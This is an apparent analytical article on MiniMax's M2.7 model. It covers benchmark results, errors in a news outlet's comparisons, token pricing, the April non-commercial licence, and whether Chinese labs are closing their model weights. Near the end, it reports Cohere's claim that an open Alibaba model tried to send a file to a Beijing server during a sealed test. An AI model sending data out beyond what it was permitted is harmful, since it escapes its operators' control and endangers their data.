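M2.7 scored 11 percentage points lower than M2.5 on τ²-Bench, in which the model acts as a telephone company's support agent and guides a simulated customer through a repair. The test measures agent work, the area in which MiniMax had invested most. M2.7 scored better than M2.5 on the index, but it wrote 55% more tokens to complete it, so it took longer and cost more.

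M2.7 also did badly on BridgeBench, a set of "vibe coding" tasks by the start-up BridgeMind, in which a model turns ordinary language into working software. According to VentureBeat, it placed 19th, while its predecessor, M2.5, placed 12th. Without the underlying scores, it is unclear how much worse M2.7 did, because closely matched models could be seven places apart. MiniMax's training may have helped more with repairs to existing projects, which automatic tests can grade, than with looser requests. However, one small company's ranking is weak evidence for that, and MiniMax's own tests of building software from a description suggest the opposite.

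### Two comparisons in CIW's article

CIW wrote that M2.7 scored 78% on SWE-bench Verified, "outperforming Claude Opus 4.6's 55%". The Opus figure is wrong. WaveSpeedAI's *Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* gives it as 80.8%, with 79.6% for Sonnet 4.6. The 55% was also implausible because Opus 4.6 scored 57.3% in MiniMax's own table on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder related test.

The 78% for M2.7 is also doubtful, because SemiAnalysis could find no score for M2.7 on this test in MiniMax's publications. If the number is right, M2.7 scored below Opus 4.6 and slightly below M2.5, for which MiniMax had reported 80.2%. The same pair of figures appears in besthub.dev's *How MiniMax M2.7 Is Pioneering Self‑Evolving AI Models*, so CIW probably repeated an error that was already circulating. The 55% may come from Opus 4.6's score of 55.6% on VIBE-Pro, MiniMax's internal test of building applications.

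CIW also compared prices, crediting WaveSpeed AI for the finding that M2.7 cost about 1/50th as much as Opus 4.6 for input tokens and 1/60th as much for output tokens. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. M2.7 cost $0.30 and $1.20.

- Input: $5.00 ÷ $0.30 ≈ 17
- Output: $25.00 ÷ $1.20 ≈ 21

M2.7 therefore cost about 1/17th as much for input and 1/21st as much for output. Anthropic charged more for prompts of over 200,000 tokens, $10 and $37.50, but those prices are still only 33 and 31 times M2.7's, and M2.7 can barely accept prompts that long. The mistake probably comes from the prices of older Opus models. Until late 2025 Anthropic charged $15 and $75 for Opus, which is 50 and 62.5 times M2.7's prices.

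In CIW's example, an agent job costs $100 on Opus and $2 on M2.7. If both models used the same number of tokens, the M2.7 figure should therefore have been $5 to $6. CIW also gave M2.7 an "effective blended cost" of about $0.06 per million tokens. That appears to be the discounted price for input that MiniMax's servers have recently processed and stored, without any new input or output. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de MiniMax-M2.7* puts a typical mixture of stored input, new input and output at $0.22.

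Prices per token can also mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Artificial Analysis spent $176 running M2.7 through its index, compared with $125 for M2.5 at identical token prices, so customers who upgraded could expect to pay about 40% more for the same work. M2.7 was still cheaper to run than Kimi K2.5, which cost $371, and GLM-5, which cost $547. It cost less than a third as much as GLM-5, its closest Chinese equivalent in ability, and this comparison is a better guide to its market position than the one with Opus.

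### How M2.7 compares in December 2026

Artificial Analysis now marks M2.7 as superseded and recommends M3, which MiniMax launched in June. M3 accepts images and video and has a context of a million tokens. MiniMax reported that M3 scored 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, less than three points above M2.7, and 66.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same 89 tasks. M3 declines questions even more often than M2.7. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted only 30.9% of the factual questions, which lowered its hallucination rate to 16.1% but also limited its correct answers to 15.0%.

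M2.7 is harder to compare with M4. M4 scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, according to 凤凰网's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), a Chinese news report of 5 December. M2.7 scored 50 in March. The scores don't show that M2.7 was the better model, because Artificial Analysis has revised the index repeatedly in between. It used version 4.0 in March and now uses version 5.0.1. It has dropped most of the March tests or replaced them with harder ones, and has changed the rest. Raschka warns that a difference between scores from two versions may come from the tests as well as from the models.

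M3 shows the size of the effect, because Artificial Analysis has scored it on both versions of the index. It scored 55 in June, according to gentic.news' *MiniMax-M3 Scores 55 on AI Index, Open-Source Lead Looms*, and scores 19 on the current version. Terminal-Bench has changed in the same way, and its old and new figures look even more alike.

| | M2.7 (March) | M3 (June) | M4 (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
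| Intelligence Index, version 4.0 | 50 | 55 | – |
| Intelligence Index, current version | – | 19 | 47 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 or 2.1 | 57.0% | 66.0% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | – | 2% | 56% |

M4 is far ahead of M2.7. Their Terminal-Bench scores are almost the same (56% for M4 and 57% for M2.7), but M4 was tested on newer tasks. M3 beat M2.7 on the old tasks and can do almost none of the new ones. M2.7 was also five points behind M3 on the old index, and would very probably score below 19 on the current one.

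M4's score of 47 matches that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest Chinese models. M4 does better than Kimi on a test of changes to real software projects (33% to 25%) but worse on Terminal-Bench 4.1 (56% to 68%). American companies still lead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on the index in November, and Ryan Lee of MiniMax has said that M4's successor will narrow the gap to Claude Opus 5.5, but hasn't promised to close it. M2.7 was in much the same position in March, close behind the leaders.

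MiniMax's prices have moved closer to American ones. M4 costs $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, more than two and a half times as much as M2.7. Anthropic charges $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, less than it charged for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's main model now costs 5 times as much as MiniMax's for input, down from about 17 times, and about 6.5 times as much for output, down from 21. M2.7 still costs $0.30 and $1.20, and three companies now sell access to it.

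## What the April licence allowed and forbade

M2.7's licence allows free non-commercial use but requires MiniMax's prior written permission for commercial use. MiniMax settled on these terms shortly before it published the weights and amended them after users objected.

### The terms

The licence is about a page long, and MiniMax wrote it by altering the MIT licence. MiniMax (2026) limited the permission to "non-commercial purposes" and replaced MIT's right to sell copies with a right to provide them. People can still copy the weights, modify them and pass them on. The current text has five clauses:

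1. Anyone who passes the model on must include the copyright notice and the licence terms.
2. Commercial users must prominently display "Built with MiniMax M2.7" on a related website, user interface, blog post, about page or documentation.
3. Nobody may use the model commercially without separate written authorisation from MiniMax, which they have to request by email.
4. "Commercial use" means any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation".
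5. Personal use is free, and so is non-commercial research or education by non-profit organisations, academic institutions and researchers.

The definition in clause 4 gives three examples of what a company may not do: sell products or services that use or rely on the model, use an API for the model to support a commercial product, or deploy a fine-tuned version for profit. The definition is not limited to these examples, so a use is judged by its purpose. A firm that runs M2.7 only for its own staff probably still needs permission, even though it sells nothing.

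The requirement to give credit comes from MiniMax's modified MIT licence. Commercial users of M2.7 also need permission, but they have more choice about where to put the credit.

An appendix prohibits five uses, for hobbyists as well as companies: illegal content, harm to minors, harmful disinformation, hate speech and discrimination, and support for "any military purpose". Read literally, the military ban extends beyond weapons and would stop an army from using M2.7 to write payroll software. A business can ask for permission under clause 3, but the appendix has no similar provision for military users.

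MiniMax took the wording of the military ban from the MiniMax model licence for M2.5. It shortened the rest of that licence's list of prohibited uses, dropping the bans on defamation, misuse of personal data and fully automated decisions, along with a general ban on breaking the law or infringing other people's rights.

The M2.7 licence restricts what people do with the model and with "any derivative work" of it, but does not define a derivative work. It does not mention the model's output, such as code or prose, or claim any rights over it, though some of the angriest complaints about the licence assumed that it did.

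It is also uncertain how far a court would enforce the licence. Copyright normally protects human creative work, but an automated calculation produces model weights. If copyright doesn't cover them, MiniMax would have to show that downloaders had agreed to a contract. M2.7's licence specifies no governing law or court, whereas M2.5's model licence specifies Singapore law and arbitration in Singapore. Even so, a company with a legal department is unlikely to build a product that depends on the licence being void.

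### Changes before and after the release

| Time | Terms |
|---|---|
| Hours before the release | MIT with a credit line, and a separate model licence with a list of forbidden uses |
| Release, 11–12 April | Non-commercial licence with four clauses, labelled "modified MIT" |
| About 13 April | MiniMax drops the "modified MIT" label |
| Later | MiniMax adds the fifth clause, on free uses |

MiniMax had prepared to release M2.7 on roughly the same terms as M2.5. In the licence thread on MiniMax's Hugging Face page, one user linked to these terms and called them "so much more reasonable". Another pointed out that the separate model licence had never taken effect. A poster in the NVIDIA forum thread *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)* looked through the history and concluded that MiniMax had replaced "a proper license" almost at the moment of release.

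NVIDIA's catalogue provides some support for this account, because two versions of its page for M2.7 contradict each other. One described the model as "ready for commercial/non-commercial use" under a "Modified MIT License". The other limited it to research and development and linked to the non-commercial licence. This stricter version was updated at about 9 a.m. Shanghai time on 12 April. NVIDIA probably wrote the permissive version from terms it had seen in advance and corrected it once the weights were out. If so, the change surprised even one of MiniMax's launch partners. Alternatively, NVIDIA may have copied the misleading label on Hugging Face.

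A user pasted the four-clause text into the licence thread, but the copy ends before the appendix of prohibited uses. Another commenter in the thread counted five banned activities, and programmers elsewhere were complaining about such a list on 12 April, so the appendix was almost certainly part of the licence from the start.

The fifth clause answers the thread's opening question of whether someone needs permission to code a commercial application with a downloaded copy. Old Zhang's AI Learning reports in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?* that Ryan Lee called self-hosted use for coding "absolutely allowed and free", and that MiniMax then added the clause. The exact date is uncertain.

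MiniMax does not seem to have changed the licence since. SemiAnalysis still describes the terms as non-commercial on a reference page that cites MiniMax's technical report from May. After M3 came out in June, a user on MiniMax's page asked Lee to apply that model's licence to M2.7 as well, so that he could use it professionally. None of the discussions and proposed edits opened on Hugging Face over the summer has a title that refers to new terms.

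MiniMax had annoyed users with a licence change once before. When M2 appeared, CyborgPaloma posted *YES!!* on the model's page to congratulate the company on choosing the MIT licence, then added a complaint that it had switched to modified MIT "after the fact without saying anything". That change tightened the terms on a model people had already downloaded. With M2.7, MiniMax tightened the terms before the release, and its later edit favoured users.

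### Four cases

| User | Four-clause text | Five-clause text |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who runs M2.7 at home to write code | Allowed by implication | Expressly allowed |
| Start-up that uses its own copy to write its product's code | Needs permission | Unclear, so it should ask |
| Company that sells API access | Needs permission | Needs permission |
| Researcher who publishes a fine-tuned version | Allowed if non-commercial | Allowed if non-commercial |

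Hobbyists were fairly safe from the beginning, because writing code for fun is not "primarily intended" to make money. But people worried about earning even small sums. One user with a large home system wrote that he might have to look for another model because he couldn't be sure of his position if he ever made "one cent". The fifth clause helps because it expressly allows people to host M2.7 themselves for coding and for building applications, agents and tools.

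A hobbyist must avoid the prohibited uses and include the notices when passing the model on, so Lee's description of personal use as having "no strings attached" isn't quite true.

Nothing in the licence makes code written by M2.7 a derivative work of the model. Another commenter on MiniMax's page assumed that it was one when he argued that hobbyists faced a much bigger problem. In his example, someone uses M2.7 at the weekend to fix a graphics driver and submits the fix to Linux, the free operating system. Google and Amazon then run that version of Linux on their commercial servers, so Linux "contains illegal code". But the hobbyist's own use was not commercial, and Google never used the model. The NVIDIA forum poster made the same assumption when he warned that people could be sued for making money from "derivatives of its output".

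The hardest case is a start-up that rents a server, downloads M2.7 and has the model write an accounting program, which the start-up then sells. Under the four-clause text, the start-up needed permission, because the general definition covers any use of the model to make something to sell. The case is hard because the finished program doesn't contain M2.7 or need it to run, so it doesn't fit MiniMax's example of a product that relies on the model.

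The fifth clause ought to have settled the matter, but MiniMax worded it badly. It allows "personal use, including self-hosted deployment for coding", followed by a list of other activities that ends with "other personal purposes". There are two ways to read this:

- Self-hosted coding always counts as personal use, whoever does it. The start-up can then go ahead. This fits Lee's statement that such coding is free, and Old Zhang's AI Learning summarises the clause in the same way.
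- Self-hosted coding is free only when it is personal. A company that writes software for sale then still needs permission. This fits the repeated word "personal", and also Lee's request that enterprises contact MiniMax, even though he said their use was "not necessarily paid".

The second reading is closer to the wording of the licence. MiniMax also left the definition of commercial use unchanged and did not specify which clause takes precedence if the two conflict. A court might well interpret the ambiguity against MiniMax because it drafted the licence, and Lee's public assurance would help the start-up. But a cautious founder would still send the email, and investors or a future buyer might insist on seeing the reply.

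The start-up could also pay for access through a host that has MiniMax's permission. One commenter compared this with the case of Cursor, a maker of coding software that had built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to the commenter, Cursor ran the model through the hosting provider Fireworks and was covered by Fireworks' agreement with Moonshot. This arrangement solves the licensing problem, but the start-up has to send its code to outside machines, which it may have wanted to avoid.

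A company that sells API access needs permission under both texts. MiniMax's examples of commercial use include selling a paid service and operating a commercial API. They also include using an API "to support or enable commercial products", which covers the businesses that buy the access. The seller therefore needs an agreement that extends to its customers.

A researcher may publish a fine-tuned version under both texts, because the opening grant includes modifying, publishing and distributing the model. The fifth clause also expressly permits non-commercial research and the modifications it requires. However, the researcher can't release the new version under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, because the ban on commercial use extends to derivative works. Any company that wants to use the fine-tuned model must ask MiniMax, no matter how much the researcher improved it. A company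 laboratory has less freedom than a university, because releasing a fine-tuned version mainly to attract customers is providing the model for a commercial purpose.

### Which hosts had permission

There is no known public list of companies that MiniMax has authorised. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M2.7 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* has listed up to six sellers of access at once: MiniMax, Together AI, Fireworks, GMI, Novita and SambaNova. It compares their speed and prices but does not cover their licences.

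Ollama, best known for software that runs models on personal computers, makes the clearest statement, describing its cloud service as "officially licensed with MiniMax for commercial usage". NVIDIA evidently has MiniMax's approval too, because the model's Hugging Face page directs users to NVIDIA's service. But that service is a free trial, and its terms limit it to evaluation.

Together AI was one of MiniMax's partners on release day. It calls itself "a preferred cloud partner for MiniMax" in *MiniMax AI*, its sales page for MiniMax's models. The page mainly advertises models newer than M2.7, but it would be odd for a preferred partner to sell M2.7 without permission.

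Fireworks created its paid listing for MiniMax M2.7 on 12 April, the day of the release. It probably had an agreement, since a company of its size is unlikely to have ignored a one-page licence that forbids this use. GMI, Novita and SambaNova probably had agreements too, but none of the four is known to have confirmed one.

Five of the six sellers, including MiniMax, charged the same prices per token. MiniMax may have made this a condition of its permission, though hosts often match the maker's price anyway. SambaNova charged about three and a half times as much for a typical mixture of tokens, but it generated 400 tokens per second, against MiniMax's 53.5. Fireworks and Together AI were also faster than MiniMax.

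### MiniMax's reason

Lee's explanation, which users quoted in the licence thread, was that over several releases MiniMax had seen its name on hosted services whose quality was "noticeably worse than what we actually shipped". He wrote that some hosts had quantized the model too far, some used the wrong template (the pattern of markers that separates a user's words from the model's), and others had quietly substituted something else, which was sometimes "not really our model".

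Customers who tried these services concluded that MiniMax's models were mediocre. "We get the reputational bill," Lee wrote. He added that the careful hosts also suffered, because nobody could tell them from the rest.

He named no hosts and gave no measurements, but the problem he described is plausible, because customers can't inspect the weights behind the answers they get. Even the established sellers of M2.7 differed slightly. Four of the five outside hosts accepted about 197,000 tokens of text at a time, which was M2.5's limit, while MiniMax and Novita accepted 205,000. Few customers would notice that difference, but a model stored at two or three bits per weight can be much worse. Hosts have a reason to store a model this way, because smaller weights need fewer chips.

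Lee also wrote that the licence was meant to balance open-source values with "business sustainability", which is a separate reason from protecting MiniMax's reputation. Even a host that serves M2.7 perfectly takes customers from MiniMax's own API.

### Would a narrower clause have been enough?

MiniMax could have required permission only from companies that sell access to the model. Every host that Lee complained about would have needed approval, and MiniMax could have refused the careless ones. The start-up with the accounting program would not have needed permission. Its customers never use M2.7, so a badly configured copy on its server would harm only the start-up.

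The licence is also too narrow for the aim Lee described, because it doesn't stop people from giving away bad versions. Soon after the release, a user announced on the model's Hugging Face page that quantized copies were available in every size down to about two bits per weight. The licence lets anyone publish such a copy for non-commercial purposes. People who try a bad copy may think less of MiniMax, just as they would after using a poor paid service.

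Several users in the thread suggested relying on MiniMax's trademark instead. One proposed letting anyone host M2.7 but allowing only those who met a published standard to call it MiniMax. The standard could require at least 8 bits per weight, the full context length and a minimum speed. A host that fell short could sell the model only under another name, which would protect MiniMax's reputation.

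MiniMax's model licence for M2.5 already gave users no right to the company's product names beyond what the required notices called for. But the credit line in its modified MIT text required commercial users to display the model's name, even if they ran the model badly. M2.7's licence still requires the credit, but MiniMax can now choose who gives it.

A trademark rule would have been harder to enforce, because MiniMax would have had to test each service repeatedly and prove that a host had served the model poorly. A permission rule requires only a list of approved hosts. This is a good reason to make hosts ask first, but it doesn't explain why MiniMax extended the rule to every other business.

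The user who proposed the trademark standard also recommended the GNU Affero General Public License, an established open-source licence. It requires anyone who modifies a program and offers it over a network to share the modified version with its users. Applied to M2.7, it might have forced a host to share its quantized weights, so customers could have checked what they were paying for. It would not have stopped the host from selling a poor version or competing with MiniMax on price.

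Lee's explanation therefore fits only the restriction on hosts well. Concern about revenue better explains the restriction on everyone else, because MiniMax's API loses a customer when a company runs M2.7 for its own programmers.

### The dispute over "open source"

The longest discussion on the model's page had 56 comments and a title accusing MiniMax of lying about "open source". Some of the comments came from a customer seeking a refund. Two other threads about the licence had 26 comments in total, and a thread thanking MiniMax for making M2.7 open source had 11.

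Critics mainly argued that "open source", in both the strict and the everyday sense, includes the right to use something commercially without asking. On MiniMax's page, the user who started the long thread called M2.7 "proprietary code with viewable weights". He wrote that a model is not open source if he needs a lawyer before he can ship a product.

Others replied that MiniMax had given away an expensive model for research and that nobody was worse off for it. One said the complaint was about "the packaging". The critic answered that his complaint was about the advertising, and that he did not object to proprietary models or to paying for them.

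He was right that M2.7 isn't open source, though MiniMax's defenders were also right that hobbyists and academics gained a strong model for free. MiniMax had partly conceded the point by calling M2.7 "open-weight" on its Hugging Face page, but Lee still wrote of "open-sourcing" it while defending the licence.

The "modified MIT" label was harder to defend, because developers had come to expect it to allow commercial use with few conditions. Moonshot used the same label for Kimi K2.5. As the programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted, that licence's modification only required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Under MiniMax's own earlier version, all commercial users had to give credit, but there were no other added conditions. A developer who saw the label on M2.7 could reasonably have assumed that commercial use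 was allowed and started building. Lee accepted this criticism, calling the label "a poor choice of framing".

One commenter predicted that the licence would drive users away from MiniMax. He said Google's Gemma 3 was a good model that had received too little attention because of its restrictive terms, and noted that Google had released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Hugging Face has still shown about 909,000 downloads of M2.7 in a single month, although such counts include automated downloads and repeat visits by the same users.

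## The view that Chinese labs are closing their models

The launch of M2.7 without weights was one of several events in March 2026 that made Chinese AI companies look less willing to share their work. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models and a prominent advocate of publishing them, resigned on 3 March. Around 15 March Zhipu, which uses the name z.ai abroad, launched GLM-5-Turbo through its API without releasing the weights. MiniMax launched M2.7 on 18 March, and within days of that launch the electronics company Xiaomi began selling access to its largest model, MiMo-V2-Pro, also without releasing the weights. Some journalists concluded that Chinese companies had given their models away while they needed attention and would now keep the best ones for paying customers.

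### The argument in spring 2026

CIW made the commercial case most fully. It described open weights as a way to win users who would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Anthropic by default. Programmers would try a free download from a company they had barely heard of, as they had with M2. But a listed company has to show its shareholders revenue that rivals can't easily take away, and free copies of its best model undercut the API that earns it. Zhipu had listed in Hong Kong one day before MiniMax, whose shares had since risen about 475%.

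Free copies of a model hurt its maker because a hosting provider has to cover only the cost of running the model, while the maker also has to recover the cost of training it. For example, VentureBeat's article on GLM-5-Turbo named five companies besides Zhipu that were selling Zhipu's open model GLM-5 on OpenRouter, and the fastest of them produced 70 tokens per second. Only Zhipu sold GLM-5-Turbo, which ran at 48 tokens per second and had almost the same price as GLM-5.

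The same figures lend some support to Ryan Lee's complaint that careless hosts damage a model's reputation. GLM-5's tool calls failed between 2.33% and 6.41% of the time, depending on the host, while GLM-5-Turbo's failed 0.67% of the time. The comparison is rough because the models differ and their customers' requests may too, but such differences give a company a reason besides revenue to keep a model on its own servers.

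VentureBeat described the strategy it saw emerging as "openness as distribution, proprietary systems as business". It expected Chinese companies to keep publishing models to attract developers, but to offer the most commercially valuable versions, for agents and coding, first as paid services. It said this would not mean the end of open-source AI from China. In its article on M2.7, published the same week, VentureBeat went further, writing that Chinese start-ups were "shifting strategy" towards the closed models that American companies had sold for years.

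The best-sourced version of the argument concerned Alibaba. The April Financial Times article *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* drew on a staff memo and on people who knew the company's thinking. One of these people complained that Lin's team had been "too focused on benchmark rankings and open source" and had done little for the cloud business. Alibaba earned most of its AI cloud revenue by renting out chips. It now also wanted customers to pay for its own models, a business that was still small, with thin margins.

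Apart from the Financial Times's account, the claim of a trend was based largely on VentureBeat's interpretation of two launches and some departures. CIW took its information about Qwen from VentureBeat, which had called it a rumour. *MiniMax's M2.7 model competes with Gemini and Opus*, a newsletter issue from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described M2.7 as "potentially signaling a strategic pivot" and credited VentureBeat for the item.

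| Company | Sold without weights | Launch in 2026 | Next top-end model with public weights | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-5-Turbo | About 15 March | GLM-5.1, 7 April | About 3 weeks |
| MiniMax | M2.7 | 18 March | M2.7 itself, 12 April | 25 days |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Pro | About 20 March | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, probably late April | 5 or 6 weeks |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 2 April | Qwen3.8-Max, 12 August | 19 weeks |

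### Zhipu and GLM-5-Turbo

GLM-5-Turbo was a variant of GLM-5, which anyone could already download. Zhipu had published GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, in February under the MIT licence, and it remained the company's main model. Zhipu tuned GLM-5-Turbo for OpenClaw and similar agent programs, which have to follow long chains of instructions reliably.

In VentureBeat's paraphrase, Zhipu said that GLM-5-Turbo was "currently" closed and that its capabilities and findings would go into the next open-source release. VentureBeat pointed out that Zhipu had promised to share what it had learned from the model, not to publish the model itself. No weights for GLM-5-Turbo are known to have appeared since.

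The next open release, GLM-5.1, came about three weeks later. It has the same architecture as GLM-5, and SemiAnalysis quotes Zhipu's description of it as a flagship for "agentic engineering", with much stronger coding. Zhipu appears to have kept its promise, since GLM-5.1 was aimed at the same kind of work as GLM-5-Turbo and came out soon after CIW's article. But outsiders can't tell how much of GLM-5-Turbo's training went into it.

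In June Zhipu published GLM-5.2, which was even more capable. Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*, reported that it was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. If Zhipu had decided in March to sell its best models and give away the rest, it would not have published this one.

In August, Zhipu also released the weights of one of its faster variants, GLM-5.3-Flash, after testing it anonymously under the name Ox Alpha, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). GLM-5-Turbo therefore looks more like a single commercial product than the start of a policy of keeping faster variants closed.

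### Alibaba and Qwen

The evidence that Alibaba is closing its models is stronger, though the staff departures that drew attention to it explain less than they seemed to. Lin resigned the day after his team released a set of small Qwen3.5 models. Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* reports that Yu Bowen, who led the later stages of Qwen's training, announced his exit the same day as Lin. Hui Binyuan, the head of Qwen's coding models, had joined Meta in January. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* attributes Lin's exit to a reorganisation, fights over resources and pressure to make money.

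Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told staff in a memo on 5 March that the company would keep its open-source strategy, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). Wu had just lost his best-known researchers and would probably have said this whatever he planned. His memo was also compatible with almost any policy, because Alibaba could publish only small models and still claim to have an open-source strategy.

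Alibaba had already been doing something like that for months. Its largest models carry the name Max, and it sold access to them without releasing the weights well before Lin left. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, a DeepLearning.AI article on a Max model from later in 2026, notes that Alibaba had kept its top Qwen models closed since late 2025. Lin's departure can't have caused a practice that began while he was in charge. The Financial Times described a change of emphasis in April, since Alibaba was already keeping its largest models closed while publishing smaller ones.

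Alibaba's releases seemed to support this view for a while. The company launched several closed models in April, including Qwen 3.6 Plus. It published the weights of Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, on 22 April, but Qwen's main release log has no entries between then and 12 August. The Qwen3.7 generation seems to have been released and replaced during those sixteen weeks without any downloadable version.

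Alibaba then released the weights of its most powerful model so far, contrary to what the spring articles had led readers to expect. Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and scheduled the weights for the following week. They appeared nine days after the launch. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, and its download page describes it as the first Max-class model in an open release.

However, the download had fewer features than the paid product. Qwen explains on the same page that the public version handles only text and always reasons at length before answering. API customers also got image input, a quick mode without the reasoning, built-in tools and a default context of a million tokens. Alibaba released the weights under its own licence, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, another DeepLearning.AI article. The weights take up about 2,400 GB at 8 bits each, equal to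 the memory of 30 H100s, so in practice the release benefited hosting providers and large companies.

Alibaba closed the top tier again three months later. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November through its API and its own apps, and *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) confirmed that the weights would stay closed. The article's summary contrasts this with "earlier Qwen flagships", but Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights. The Chinese news item *阿里正式发布Qwen4* (钛媒体) reports that Alibaba will publish the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models one after another.

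The Financial Times account has held up best of the spring reports, because its source also said that Alibaba would keep releasing advanced open models "in some areas". Qwen3.8-Max was a bigger exception than that wording suggested, but it is the only one so far.

### Xiaomi and MiMo-V2-Pro

Xiaomi's position was easy to misread in March because it announced so little. Its launch page for MiMo-V2-Pro listed API prices of $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for prompts of ordinary length, but did not mention weights. The model had over a trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active. A 23 March copy of *MiMo*, a listing on the new-products site Product Hunt, still showed the model as launched "this week".

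Xiaomi had published the previous model in the family, MiMo-V2-Flash, under the MIT licence in December 2025, according to European Open Source AI Index's *MiMo*. MiMo-V2-Pro was about three times as large. A reader could reasonably have guessed that Xiaomi had adopted Alibaba's practice of releasing smaller models for download and selling access to the largest.

That guess proved wrong a few weeks later, when Xiaomi released the weights of its next series, MiMo-V2.5, most likely on 28 April. The top model in the series, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*. It is practically the same size as the closed model it replaced. In its notice to developers, Xiaomi allowed commercial use and further training "without additional authorization". These terms are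 far more generous than MiniMax's terms for M2.7, set two weeks earlier.

MiMo-V2-Pro itself does not appear to have been published. Few people are likely to need it, since a better model of the same size is free. Unlike MiniMax, Xiaomi earns most of its money from phones and other devices, so the argument about listed companies that depend on API revenue never fitted it well.

### What buyers stood to lose

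CIW argued that customers could not upgrade to M2.7 without depending on a Chinese company's servers. It warned that the United States might extend its export controls or data rules to Chinese APIs, and American customers could then lose the model even if MiniMax wanted to keep serving them. VentureBeat added that MiniMax has to obey Chinese law as well as the law of the customer's country, which makes its API hard to sell in regulated industries or for government work.

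The argument is sound, but the immediate loss in March was smaller than CIW implied. Customers who ran M2.5 themselves still had it. If they wanted something better, they could download GLM-5, which was about as capable as M2.7 but more expensive to run, because its weights need at least ten H100s at 8 bits, compared with four for M2.7. Without M2.7's weights, these customers had to pay more to upgrade, but they did not have to use anyone's API.

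*中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026), a Chinese commentary on foreign companies that use Chinese models, describes how a US government order led to customers losing access to an American AI service overnight. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly find out which users were foreign, so it took both models offline for everyone. Access returned after 18 days, with conditions.

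CIW's point about legal risk therefore applies to any closed model, wherever its maker is based. A German bank that had chosen Claude to avoid depending on China would have lost access to Fable 5 that day, while one running GLM-5.1 in its own data centre would have been unaffected. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, DeepLearning.AI's article on GLM-5.2, notes that Zhipu released the model one day after the restrictions and argues that such measures make open weights more attractive.

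王 reports that three large software and information companies (Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey, and Thomson Reuters) had already replaced the closed American models beneath their products with downloadable Chinese ones. According to 王, they feared price rises and competition from their suppliers, as well as government orders. The cut-off can't explain all of these decisions, since Cursor had launched its model based on Kimi K2.5 in March. But the decisions suggest that foreign customers value weights for the reasons CIW gave.

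This weakens CIW's commercial argument. If customers abroad choose Chinese models because they can keep a copy, a Chinese company that closes its models gives up its main advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. MiniMax earned most of its revenue abroad, so it had more to lose than most. CIW itself said that developers could leave M2.7 as easily as they had adopted it.

Having the weights does not remove every risk. Stan reports that in October the Canadian AI company Cohere said an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed environment. A company that hosts a model itself can block such a connection, which is harder when the conversation already takes place on someone else's computers. A government can also forbid its contractors to use Chinese models at all, including downloaded copies.

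### Three claims in one headline

CIW's headline, "MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades", combines a fact about one model with a claim about a whole industry. A third claim, broader than the first and narrower than the second, is that Chinese companies are closing their best models, and the evidence for each of the three is different.

CIW correctly reported that MiniMax had closed one model, but this stopped being true within days. The broader claim that open release was ending did not fit CIW's own article, which called the shift "selective, not universal" and named DeepSeek as a company that was still publishing its models. The claim fits the following months even less, since every company in the supposed trend published weights in April: Zhipu on the 7th, MiniMax on the 12th, Alibaba on the 22nd and Xiaomi most likely on the 28th. DeepSeek also published V4-Pro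 that spring.

Larger releases followed in the summer. On 27 July Moonshot published the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about twelve times as many as M2.7. It also published a technical report and some of the software it had used for training. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (闫, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, presented the release as a Chinese gift to poorer countries. Xinhua has an obvious interest in presenting it that way, but anyone can check that the weights were published.

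By then commentators were describing the opposite trend. Two days after Kimi K3's release, and less than four months after CIW had announced the end of the era, Wang (2026) wrote in *China's GenAI race shifts to open source ecosystems* that Chinese companies were building their competition with the United States around open models. Wang and CIW each drew large conclusions from the latest model releases at the time.

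The claim that companies are closing their best models is harder to dismiss. Four Chinese companies launched or sold a flagship in the last weeks of 2026, and only one of the four models has public weights.

| Company | Flagship | Weights on 5 December 2026 | Company's plan for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Closed | None announced; smaller Qwen4 models will be open |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.4 | Not yet published | Release after safety work |
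| MiniMax | M4 | Not yet published | Release pending |
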